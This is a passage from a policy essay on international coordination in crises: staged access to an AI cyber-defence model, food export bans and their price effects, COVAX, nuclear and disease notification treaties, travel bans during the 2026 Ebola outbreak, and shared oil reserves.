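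Companies have also published technical findings before governments did. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems, which protected its reputation better than waiting to be found out. Five days later it traced the attack to software from the company SolarWinds, which government departments also used. FireEye then worked with Microsoft and another company to disable some of the hackers' tools. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service four months later.

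The alarm over Mythos also brought some governments together. In May, it prompted American and Chinese officials to discuss reviving an emergency channel for AI, officials told the Los Angeles Times.

The value of an early start depends on how soon attackers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, the first partners had 8 to 14 months to repair their systems, while ENISA had about 3 to 9. Those who waited still benefited from the partners' work, because a repair to widely used software reaches everybody. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was repaired. Frank Elderson of the ECB said this might now take 30 minutes instead of weeks. An organisation that installs repairs slowly may therefore be in more danger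 after a partner discovers a flaw than before.

Investigators could use data to test whether staged release left some countries worse protected. The strongest evidence that it did would be an attack using a flaw that a Glasswing partner had already found but not yet reported to the software's maker. Without such a case, they could compare similar organisations with and without access.

The ECB is well placed to make this comparison because it supervises banks with and without Mythos under the same rules, and EU law requires them to report major cyber incidents. It should compare changes over time, since American subsidiaries may have been better defended all along. If serious incidents fell from 10 to 6 a year at banks with Mythos and from 10 to 9 at the others, access might explain the difference of three. But serious incidents are rare, so a few months of data could easily mislead. The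 number of severe flaws each bank found and repaired in its own software between April and September would give an earlier answer. Outside the EU, where most of the waiting took place, someone would first have to start collecting the figures.

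## How one country's self-protection worsens a shared shortage

No other country lost anything when Malaysia blocked Grok, but an insulating measure protects one country by passing a shortage or risk to others. Export bans are a typical example. When a large exporter stops selling rice, its customers have to look elsewhere, which pushes up the price for everybody. If several large countries insulate themselves at once, the shortage abroad grows, which gives the remaining countries a reason to do the same. Economists have worked out this mechanism most precisely for food.

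### How insulation raises the world price

Suppose a drought shrinks the world's wheat harvest. The price has to rise until demand falls to match supply. Let *r* be the size of that rise if no government intervenes. Now suppose countries with a share *s* of the market keep a fraction *c* of any world price rise out of their home markets. Exporters can do this by restricting exports, and importers by cutting tariffs or paying subsidies.

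If the world price rises by *p*, people in the insulated countries face a rise of only (1 − *c*)*p*, so they cut back less. The harvest is no bigger, so everyone else has to cut back more. The average rise that consumers face must still equal *r*:

*s*(1 − *c*)*p* + (1 − *s*)*p* = *r*, and therefore *p* = *r*/(1 − *sc*).

*Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2011) uses a fuller version of this model to study food crises. The simplified version here assumes that demand and supply respond equally to prices in every country. The share *s* refers to world supply and demand, not to exports. In the months after a harvest, when farmers cannot grow more, only the share of consumption matters.

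With *r* = 10% and *c* = 0.5, the formula gives these price rises:

| Share of the market that insulates | World price, which the other countries pay | Home price in insulated countries |
|---|---|---|
| One very small country | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

A small country can halve its own price rise by insulating, whatever other countries do. If 60% of the market has already insulated, a country outside that group faces a rise of 14.3% and can cut it to 7.1% by joining. But once every country has joined, the world price is up 20% and every home price is up 10%, the same home price rise as if nobody had acted. Martin and Anderson compare this to a stadium crowd that stands up for a better view.

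In that last case, no country's consumers gain, but importing countries transfer money to exporting countries. The importers pay 20% more for wheat that they sell at home for 10% more, and their governments cover the difference through subsidies or lost tariff revenue.

The 14.3% rise in the world price assumes that consumers everywhere respond equally to higher prices. But poor households often have to cut back sharply when food prices rise. If consumers in the insulated 60% would normally respond twice as strongly as those elsewhere, shielding them removes more of the world's adjustment to the shortage, and the world price rises by 16%.

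Real countries also have bad harvests of their own and change their trade barriers in response. Martin, Mamun and Minot (2025), in *Implications of food trade policy for domestic and international food price volatility*, conclude that insulation makes domestic food prices less stable in almost every country once these national shocks are included. If so, most governments, including those that appear to benefit in the table, would do better if all of them stopped insulating.

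### The rice crisis of 2007–08

In 2008 the price of rice nearly tripled in under four months, although the world was harvesting more rice than ever and stocks were not especially low. Slayton (2009), in *Rice Crisis Forensics*, blames the governments of India, Vietnam and the Philippines. The dates below come mainly from his account. Those for China, Egypt and Cambodia come from *What’s Behind the Surge in Global Rice Prices?*

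| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2007 | Vietnam reaches its export quota and stops most new sales |
| October 2007 | India halts exports of ordinary rice, then allows them only above a minimum price that few buyers would pay |
| December 2007 | China announces an export tax |
| February 2008 | Vietnam stops new sales again after reopening for less than three weeks |
| March 2008 | Egypt and Cambodia announce temporary bans |
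| 1 April 2008 | India returns to an outright ban |
| 17 April 2008 | The Philippines pays about $1,200 a tonne for Vietnamese rice, up from $716 five weeks earlier |
| May 2008 | The Philippines abandons a tender; the US permits Japan to re-export more than 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice |
| June 2008 | Vietnam allows new sales |

India and Vietnam supplied 34% of the world's rice exports in 2007. India banned rice exports because it was short of wheat. After a poor harvest it had imported 6.7 million tonnes of wheat, and the opposition attacked the government for it. With elections approaching, the government cut wheat imports and kept rice at home to fill the gap, which caused a rice shortage in Africa.

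The Philippines made the shortage worse through its buying. Vietnam had promised it nearly 622,000 tonnes of rice for the first quarter of 2008 but delivered only about 321,000. By early February, the Philippine state food agency had enough stock for eight days. The agency then bid publicly for large quantities, and each new price led other traders to expect a higher one. When news of the April purchase reached Vietnam, people rushed to buy, and the price of rice in Ho Chi Minh City doubled in two days, even though Vietnam had imposed restrictions to protect its own consumers.

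Prices fell once buyers had reason to expect more supply. Within about a week in May, the Philippines withdrew from the market, Washington released Japan's stocks, and Pakistan confirmed that it had another million tonnes to sell. These events came too close together to tell which mattered most.

Slayton's account is persuasive, but he does not measure how much the bans contributed. Martin and Anderson tried to. For each country, they divided the domestic price by the world price. If this ratio falls while the world price is rising, the country has kept part of the rise out of its own market. They then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to countries that consume more.

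Between 2005 and 2008, the average ratio for rice fell by 46%, which was counted as adding 46% to the world price. The price actually rose by 127%, so other causes must have added about 55%, because 1.46 × 1.55 is almost 2.27. Insulation's share of the two contributions is 46/(46 + 55), or about 45%. For wheat, the average ratio fell by 28% and the world price rose by 114%, so insulation's share was almost 30%. That is close to its share in the example above, where insulation by 60% of the market causes 4.3 of the 14.3 percentage points.

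These estimates are rough, so it is safer to say that insulation caused a large part of the rise than to rely on the exact percentages. The method works best for small changes. Offsetting a 46% fall completely takes an 85% rise, so the true share for rice could be higher. But domestic prices can lag behind world prices because of transport costs or long contracts, and the method counts that lag as policy. The data for developing countries were also weaker after 2004.

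### Masks and vaccines

Governments did the same with medical goods in 2020. Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment on 4 March, when Italy had Europe's worst outbreak. The EU soon required licences for exports to countries outside it, and Germany lifted its ban. These changes reopened trade between members but moved the barrier to the EU's outer border, where it affected countries with no vote on the decision. By late April, according to the World Trade Organization, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly exports of medical goods.

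COVAX was meant to prevent the same scramble for vaccines. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, set it up with international partners in April 2020. According to Gavi, participants would buy doses together and share the risk that some vaccines might fail, and donors would pay for the poorest countries' doses. COVAX aimed to deliver more than 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

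Much of that supply depended on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In spring 2021, when India was recording more than 400,000 infections on some days, its government stopped the company's exports. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine* calls this the most serious of COVAX's supply problems. COVAX's contract with the company could not override the government's decision. Richer countries had bought directly from other manufacturers, which left COVAX with few alternatives.

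In September 2021 COVAX lowered its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses, according to Medical Xpress' *Covax eyes vaccines for just 20% of people in poor nations* (2021). Gavi's *COVAX Key Strategic Issues*, a paper for its board, projected that only about 620 million of the doses bought in advance would be available by December, and still listed exports as an uncertainty. COVAX delivered roughly 910 million doses in 2021, about a third of them in December, according to Press Herald's *Covax facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). By Gavi's own count, the total had reached nearly 1.9 billion by the end of 2022, with about 90% going to lower-income economies. COVAX therefore came close to its original target a year late, after many people had already caught the virus.

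India's government is hard to blame for keeping vaccines at home during such an outbreak. An Indian minister would have had to explain to dying people's families why doses were leaving the country. The government is also hard to blame for keeping rice at home, because poor Indian households spend much of their income on it. An arrangement that works only if ministers put foreigners ahead of their own citizens will probably fail when people most need it.

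Vaccines also differ from the wheat in the model because export limits can reduce their total supply. Manufacturers need filters, bags and chemicals from several countries. In April 2021 the Serum Institute's chief executive publicly asked the US president to lift limits on exports of these materials. A country that hoards one of them can delay doses everywhere, including those it has ordered for itself.

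### Can better information prevent export bans?

After the food crisis, the G20, a group of the largest economies, founded the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011 to give governments better information and a place to talk. AMIS covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its members are the G20, Spain and seven other countries important in food markets. Together they typically account for 80–90% of production, consumption and trade in these crops.

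AMIS has two main parts. In the Information Group, national experts report their countries' harvests, stocks and trade. A secretariat hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) checks the figures for political bias, fills in gaps, and publishes a market report ten times a year. In the Rapid Response Forum, senior officials discuss how to react when markets become tense. The Forum can agree on a statement, but it cannot forbid an export ban. It also has no grain to release, whereas oil-importing countries can draw on emergency stocks.

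Better information could have helped in 2008, when buyers panicked although there was enough rice. But in the model, even a government that knows the exact size of the world harvest has an incentive to restrict exports, because doing so can halve its own price rise.

In Rural 21's *AMIS* (2023), Denis Drechsler argues that the system has worked. He points out that governments' trade measures were relatively few and brief during the pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine, and says the Forum helped governments agree to keep trade open. His claim needs careful testing because he manages the system.

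AMIS was first tested in 2012, when droughts hit North America, southern Europe and the Black Sea region. Its members decided not to convene the Forum, partly because a meeting could suggest a crisis and frighten the markets, according to Food Security Portal's *AMIS Can Help Global Policymakers Prepare for High Food Prices*. That October, the American chair announced that large exporters had avoided bans (United States Mission to the UN Agencies in Rome, *United States, as Chair of the G20 Agricultural Market Information System Group*, 2012). But prices had already stopped rising by September, and biofuel producers had used less of the harvest than in earlier years, as Future Agricultures notes. Governments therefore had less reason to ban exports, with or without AMIS.

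The war in Ukraine was a harder test for the Forum, which met on 5 March 2022, nine days after the invasion. Its participants agreed to avoid "any measures that would disrupt global food trade". The Food Security Portal's *Extraordinary Meeting of the AMIS Rapid Response Forum* lists Indonesia, but not India, among those present.

Indonesia supplies about 60% of the world's exports of palm oil, which is not one of AMIS's four crops. It banned those exports on 28 April and lifted the ban in late May. India banned wheat exports on 13 May. According to Food Security Portal's *Food export restrictions have eased as the Russia-Ukraine war continues*, restrictions by 23 countries affected almost 17% of traded food calories at the peak in May. In April 2008, before AMIS existed, restrictions by 19 countries affected 15.3%.

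Some of the measures were milder than they sounded. India, for example, honoured existing contracts and until September exported more wheat than in the previous year. By mid-July the share of trade affected had fallen to 7.3%, which fits Drechsler's point about short restrictions. But food prices had also been falling since May, helped by good summer harvests, so governments had less to fear from reopening trade. With two large food exporters at war, there might have been more bans without AMIS, though nobody has shown this.

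The effect on prices is less encouraging. Martin and Minot (2022), in *The impacts of price insulation on world wheat markets*, estimate that insulation roughly doubled the rise in world wheat prices between 2020 and mid-2022. Insulation would then account for half of the rise, compared with almost 30% in the earlier crisis. The two studies use different methods, so insulation's share may not have grown, but the comparison shows no sign of improvement. Martin and Minot's estimate also covers measures by importers, which a count of export bans misses.

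India provided another test in 2023, when it chaired the G20, the group that had founded AMIS. That July, worried about food prices before a general election, it banned exports of ordinary white rice. Over the next 14 months, world prices averaged about 20% above their level just before the ban, according to *India lifts export restrictions on rice* by IFPRI, a food policy research institute. IFPRI puts the extra cost to consumers in sub-Saharan Africa at $3.8 billion. This estimate is on the high side because it attributes the whole price rise to India and includes rice that African farmers grew themselves. Indian shoppers gained little measurable benefit. They were still paying about 10% more than before when the government began lifting the restrictions in late 2024. India removed the last restrictions in March 2025, according to Semafor's *India eases rice export rules*.

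AMIS may still prevent some panic buying. FAO's *Evaluation of the Financial Support by the World Bank Group* (2017) found that users considered AMIS data reliable, but that does not show that the data changed ministers' minds. The best evidence would be a government dropping a ban it had prepared after a Forum meeting, and none of these accounts describes such a case.

Governments also often fail to tell each other about their export restrictions. World Trade Organization rules require members to report them, but in 2022 members reported only 13 of 64 measures, 12 of them after they had taken effect. That year, members could not agree on general limits, but they did agree not to restrict exports of food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. Exporters give up little under such a narrow exemption, so it is easier to keep in a crisis than a promise never to ban exports.

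### What would run short in an AI crisis

The model applies to AI wherever one country's use leaves less for others. No AI crisis has produced such a shortage on a large scale yet, but expert responders are a likely candidate. Suppose an AI-driven attack hits five countries that each need 10 specialist teams, and only 40 teams exist. If they share equally, each gets 8. If three countries each keep 10 at home, the other two get 5 each, and their shortfall rises from 20% to 50%.

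Countries that hoard responders could also hurt themselves, because attackers can use an unprotected bank in one country to break into banks in another. In this respect an AI crisis would be more like an epidemic than a food shortage, in which hunger in Senegal does not reduce India's rice harvest. A government would therefore have a selfish reason to send some of its specialists abroad.

Computing power is also scarce, because data centres take a long time to build. After a failure at a major AI provider, hospitals and banks in many countries might need capacity for a replacement at the same time. If the countries that host most data centres ordered them to serve domestic customers first, customers elsewhere would compete for the remaining capacity, as rice importers competed for supplies in 2008.

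Unlike a harvest, computing power can move quickly from one use to another. Developers could pause training new models and free the chips for urgent work, which would reduce the original shortage. Companies can also prioritize by need instead of nationality. When demand for its cloud services jumped in March 2020, Microsoft put hospitals and emergency services first and limited its free offers. An agreement to exempt hospitals from any national restriction would resemble the one that exempts humanitarian food.

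Scarcity only partly explains why early access to defensive tools is limited. Some American officials feared that giving Mythos to more organisations would slow the government's own use of it, which is the same concern that motivates an export ban. More computing power would remove that conflict, but wider access would still carry the risk of a leak.

The model does not apply to a warning or a patch, a small program that repairs a flaw, because a country can send copies of either and keep its own. A government may have other reasons to wait, such as keeping a flaw secret until the repair is ready, but withholding the patch after that saves nothing for its own citizens. Installing a patch can still take scarce staff, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, so a hospital may receive one on the first day and have nobody free to install it until the following week.

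## Duties to notify other states: nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

When a country warns others of a reactor accident or an epidemic, its neighbours may close their borders to its people or stop buying its food. Governments have therefore sometimes kept quiet until foreigners noticed. After two such failures, states accepted duties to notify each other. Today's AI incident-reporting laws do not impose such duties.

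### What a notification duty has to settle

A duty to notify needs a trigger that determines which events a state must report. If the threshold is too high, officials can decide that a doubtful event does not qualify, while a low threshold can swamp recipients with reports, as it can for AI incidents. The duty must also set a deadline and name a recipient. Someone must be able to question a state that stays silent, and a state that reports needs some protection from its neighbours' reactions.

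The table compares the two main international duties to notify. The first comes from the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the Centre for International Law reproduces in *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Reports under it go through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy. The second comes from the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO).

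| | Nuclear accidents (1986) | Disease outbreaks (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Any event that may be an international health emergency |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to notify |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO |
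| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident; then its cause, forecasts, measurements and protective steps | Laboratory results, cases, deaths and measures, as far as available |
| Verification | None | WHO can follow up other reports and demand a reply within 24 hours |
| Protection for the reporting state | It can give details in confidence | Other states must justify restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice |

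### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish officials pressed for an answer. It gave a full account only on 25 August, 121 days after the explosion.

Some protective measures work best in the first days after a nuclear accident. Half of the radioactive iodine decays within eight days, so keeping cows off contaminated grass does the most good at the start. But no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, as the newsletter The Option Space notes in a comparison of past disasters.

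Once governments knew about the fallout, they set different restrictions on food. West Germany's federal experts recommended a maximum of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), while the state of Hesse allowed only 20. Italy temporarily banned the sale of leafy vegetables. An earlier Soviet warning would have given these authorities more time, but they would still have had to decide how cautious to be.

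Common limits came later. At the end of May 1986 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, agreed to limit caesium in food imported from non-member countries to 370 becquerels per kilogram for milk and baby food and 600 for other products. In 1987 it adopted a law that set limits in advance for the next accident. In 1989 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, recommended a limit of 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram for food in international trade.

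The Codex limits were voluntary and did not prevent a repeat. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, 55 countries and territories restricted Japanese food, although Japan's own caesium limits were stricter than the Codex figure. The EU kept some restrictions until 2023. An agreed limit gives ministers a standard to cite, but it does not make shoppers trust the food.

### Why rivals agreed within five months

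The IAEA's member states adopted two conventions, on notification and on assistance, at a special session that ended on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The Option Space credits this speed partly to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, both Cold War blocs trusted the agency's experts, and its staff could draft treaties. The harm had also crossed borders, and nobody could dispute its source. Moscow's new policy of openness helped too. The negotiators could also build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in the two years before the accident.

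The conventions also required little of governments, which had to promise to notify other states of an accident but did not have to close reactors or admit inspectors. Any country with reactors might be the victim of the next accident, so even the Soviet Union stood to gain from joining.

Other accidents did not lead to treaties. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in the United States partly melted in 1979, hardly any radiation escaped, and other countries mostly just revised their own procedures. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. A few cases cannot show which condition mattered most, but they suggest that adopting treaties within five months, as happened after Chernobyl, is unusually fast.

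The notification convention requires states to report an accident "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened decides whether it could matter to other states. The IAEA must pass on the reports it receives, but it has no power to investigate a state that sends none. The convention's list of covered facilities includes every reactor but not nuclear weapons, so reports of weapons accidents are voluntary. The assistance convention lets a country ask for help but does not oblige anyone to send it. Neither convention sets rules for when governments should evacuate people or ban food, and states can opt out of binding dispute settlement under both.

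Some of these gaps were exposed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no government reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts in Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply even if the release had come from its territory.

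### How the health rules work

The earlier health regulations covered only a short list of named diseases, so they did not apply to new diseases. In February 2003 China told WHO about an outbreak of severe pneumonia, later named SARS, roughly three months after the first known case. WHO's members responded by adopting the present regulations in 2005.

Under these rules, national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report from, for example, a district hospital. They ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, must always be notified.

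WHO can ask a state to verify a news report or a doctor's message without waiting for an official notification from the government. If the state refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it.

WHO's director-general then decides whether the event is an international emergency, after consulting the affected state. The declaration comes with non-binding recommendations. Article 43 allows a country to go further if its measures rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than necessary. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) explains that the country must notify WHO of these measures within 48 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider, but it cannot fine it or lift the measures.

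### COVID-19 and Omicron

WHO first learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a public statement by health officials in Wuhan, not from a notification by China. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for replying. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January.

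WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020 and advised against travel restrictions. The next day the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. Many other governments did little for several weeks, but by April nearly every country had restricted travel. Chatham House lists WHO's lack of enforcement powers as one reason nobody coordinated these responses.

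South Africa followed the notification rules in November 2021. On 25 November, within days of identifying a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, its scientists announced the discovery. That evening, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. The United States and dozens of other governments then imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the restrictions to punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

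The bans targeted the countries that had found the variant, but Omicron had already spread elsewhere. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. South African researchers also warned that cancelled flights could leave their laboratories short of the chemicals they needed to track it. Britain removed the last countries from its list of restricted countries in mid-December, because Omicron was by then spreading in Britain.

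A travel ban can still be useful. Völkerrechtsblog cites studies finding that travel restrictions delay a disease rather than keep it out, and even a short delay can give hospitals time to prepare or people time to get vaccinated. But a government that wants this delay could test or quarantine arrivals from every place where the variant might be circulating, instead of singling out the country that reported it.

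### The amended rules and the Ebola outbreak of 2026

WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The notification deadlines stayed the same. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and gave WHO a stronger role in helping countries obtain medical products. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

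The first emergency under the amended rules came four months later, over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (hereafter Congo) and Uganda of Bundibugyo virus, which causes Ebola disease and has no approved vaccine. PAHO (2026), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that Uganda confirmed its first case, a man who had come from Congo, on 15 May. On 17 May, WHO's director-general declared an emergency, the first time a director-general had done so before convening the expert committee.

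On 22 May, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised other countries against suspending flights or refusing entry. At the time, Uganda had two confirmed Ebola cases, both linked to Congo. MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Rising Ebola cases bring back travel bans and screenings* (2026) list the measures governments took.

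| Authority | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Bars non-citizens who were in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days |
| Canada | Bars residents of the same three countries for 90 days |
| Bahrain | Bars foreigners who were in those countries in the previous 30 days |
| Rwanda | Bars foreigners who were in Congo in the previous 30 days |
| Thailand | Admits travellers from Congo and Uganda through one airport, then quarantines them for at least 21 days |
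| India | Screens arrivals |
| EU Health Security Committee | Sees no immediate need for screening |

Risk does not easily explain some of these differences. South Sudan was on three of the lists, although WHO had recorded no cases there by 22 May. Rwanda borders both Congo and Uganda, yet it barred only people who had been in Congo, where the outbreak was much larger.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that travel restrictions over Ebola could discourage countries from reporting cases openly (Tasamba, 2026, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). In July, the head of Africa's disease control agency said that countries should not suffer for being transparent. Uganda had by then gone three weeks without a new case, but the United States had recently tightened its restrictions (Africanews, 2026, *Africa CDC urges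 U.S. to lift Uganda Ebola travel restrictions*).

Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 confirmed cases, while Congo's kept growing. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths there. Caution about travellers from Congo looks more reasonable in hindsight than the restrictions on Uganda.

A government can object to travel bans against its own country and still want one when a neighbour has an outbreak. Uganda closed its border with Congo for four weeks in May, with exemptions for food, cargo and Ebola response teams. In October it barred people who had been in Congo from changing planes in Uganda, after two travellers who had passed through tested positive in Nigeria and Kenya, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026).

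### When it pays to report

A simple calculation shows how such bans affect the decision to report. Suppose that a country that reports an outbreak loses 10 in trade and travel but receives foreign help worth 2, for a net loss of 8. If the government stays silent and others find out anyway, the country loses the same 10, plus 4 in damaged trust, and gets no help. If the probability that others find out is *q*, the average loss from silence is 14*q*, so reporting leads to a smaller loss only if *q* is above 8/14, or about 57%.

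If other countries' restrictions did half as much damage, reporting would mean a loss of 3 and silence a loss of 9*q*, which lowers the threshold to 33%. If the restrictions stayed the same but the help was worth 6, the threshold would be 4/14, or about 29%. Either change makes reporting the better choice in more cases. The example leaves out the harm the outbreak does at home, which gives a government another reason to ask for help early.

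Some hazards are much harder to hide than others. Chernobyl was almost certain to be discovered once the cloud reached Sweden's detectors. An outbreak in a remote district can stay hidden for longer. An AI agent's break-in may be harder still for outsiders to notice, as the Medicare case suggests, so a government or company that keeps quiet about one runs less risk of being found out.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

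Indonesia objected to sharing virus samples because others benefited from them. In the mid-2000s it had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It sent samples for free to laboratories in WHO's influenza network, where scientists used them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. In a pandemic, rich countries would have bought most of the limited supply, and Indonesia might have had to pay a high price or go without.

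In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it was withholding virus samples. This made it harder for foreign scientists to tell whether the virus was becoming more dangerous to people, including Indonesians. The health regulations gave WHO little leverage, because they require governments to report cases but do not clearly require them to share the virus.

In May 2011, after four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic in exchange for benefits. A vaccine maker that wants the viruses signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving at least 10% at affordable prices. Companies that use WHO's influenza network also pay a combined $28 million a year, which was about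 half the network's running costs when the framework began.

The framework gives countries a concrete reason to share before anyone knows who will need the vaccine. But there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so the promises about vaccines remain untested. Even if a company wants to deliver, its government could block exports, as happened to COVAX's main supplier.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

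The framework covers only influenza, so it did nothing for countries that shared samples of the COVID-19 virus. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production, with at least half of that share donated.

The rules for sharing pathogens and benefits belong in an annex to the WHO pandemic agreement, which countries cannot sign until the annex is finished. Wealthier countries have pressed for fast sharing, with users allowed to stay anonymous in some versions, and have resisted enforceable contracts for everyone who receives the material. Developing countries fear that they would give up their data with no guarantee of vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. In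 May 2026, during the Ebola outbreak, WHO's members gave themselves another year to finish the annex.

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival proposals from African countries and the EU. Both include legally binding contracts, but they still differ on where samples and data should be held and when a user should start to owe something in return. On 13 November, after two more weeks of talks, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

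James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that the exchange rests on weak leverage, because a company can often obtain a pathogen from another source. He also argues that tying access to payment slows scientists down. He would impose the duties when a company seeks permission to sell its product, because governments control that step.

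Omicron supports the first part of Love's argument, since Dutch scientists could have supplied the variant if South Africa had refused. Indonesia had more bargaining power because its H5N1 samples were harder to replace. But Love's alternative relies on governments with large drug markets to impose duties on companies to benefit people abroad, and some of these governments have been slow to accept enforceable contracts that would serve the same purpose.

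### Faster warnings, different responses

There is some evidence that countries now report outbreaks sooner. WHO heard about SARS from China about three months after the first known cases, but learned of COVID-19 within weeks. In a 2010 study of WHO's outbreak reports, Emily Chan and colleagues found that both discovery and public announcement had become faster between 1996 and 2009. Much of that period came before the present regulations took effect in 2007, and the internet was spreading at the same time, so the duty to notify cannot explain all of the improvement.

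WHO has also become quicker to declare emergencies. In 2014 it took more than four months after West Africa's Ebola outbreak became known, compared with two days in 2026. But the faster declaration could not make up for late detection, because the virus had already crossed a border. Völkerrechtsblog links the delay in Washington to cuts in American aid, which had ended the work of thousands of community health workers who watched for unusual illness.

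There are too few nuclear cases to support firm conclusions. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the first day, but it could hardly have hidden the accident, since the tsunami was on live television. Nobody reported the ruthenium release, which is a better test of whether a state will report an embarrassing accident it might be able to hide.

It is also unclear how much travel bans discourage reporting. South Africa announced further variants in 2022 despite the bans it faced over Omicron, and WHO praised Uganda's openness while the restrictions were in force. But both countries chose to report, and the record would not include an outbreak that a government successfully concealed out of fear.

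There is much less evidence that responses have converged. At Fukushima, Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres away. During the Ebola outbreak, governments received the same assessment from WHO, but their measures ranged from no screening to a 90-day ban. The European Community's food limits are the clearest exception, because its members agreed on the measure itself and made it law.

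A narrower agreement might work for travel. WHO asks health workers to monitor people exposed to Ebola for 21 days, yet Bahrain and Rwanda barred travellers who had been in an affected country up to 30 days earlier. Governments could agree before the next outbreak that any country imposing an entry ban will apply it only to people who were in an affected country within the monitoring period, and will lift it for places that WHO has declared free of the disease. Countries could still choose not to impose a ban, and a country in Uganda's position would know when its people could travel again.

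## Shared reserves and emergency credit: oil shocks and the 2008 financial crisis

A warning alone does not give a government the supplies to get through a shortage, so the government may hoard. A shared reserve gives it another way to protect its people. Oil-importing countries created one after the 1973 oil shock, and central banks made a similar arrangement for dollars in 2007 and 2008.

### How pooling changes the incentives

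Suppose ten countries each import 100 barrels of oil a day, and exporters might cut 40 barrels from any one country's supply for political reasons. Without an agreement, each country has reason to stockpile, outbid the others or try to please the exporters. If they agree to share any loss equally, each gives up only 4 barrels. An embargo then does less damage to its target, so exporters have less reason to try one.

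Sharing helps much less if all ten countries lose 40 barrels at once, because none has oil to spare. They then need oil in storage. But a country that expects help from the others may store too little, so the pool also needs a rule on how much each member must hold. Members also have to believe that the others will share, because a government that expects its partners to keep their oil in an emergency will hoard as it did before.

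### Every importer for itself, 1973–74

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they saw as Israel's supporters. *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means* (Kilian, Plante and Richter, 2026) puts the loss at a little more than 6% of world supply. The price of Gulf crude had nearly quadrupled by January 1974.

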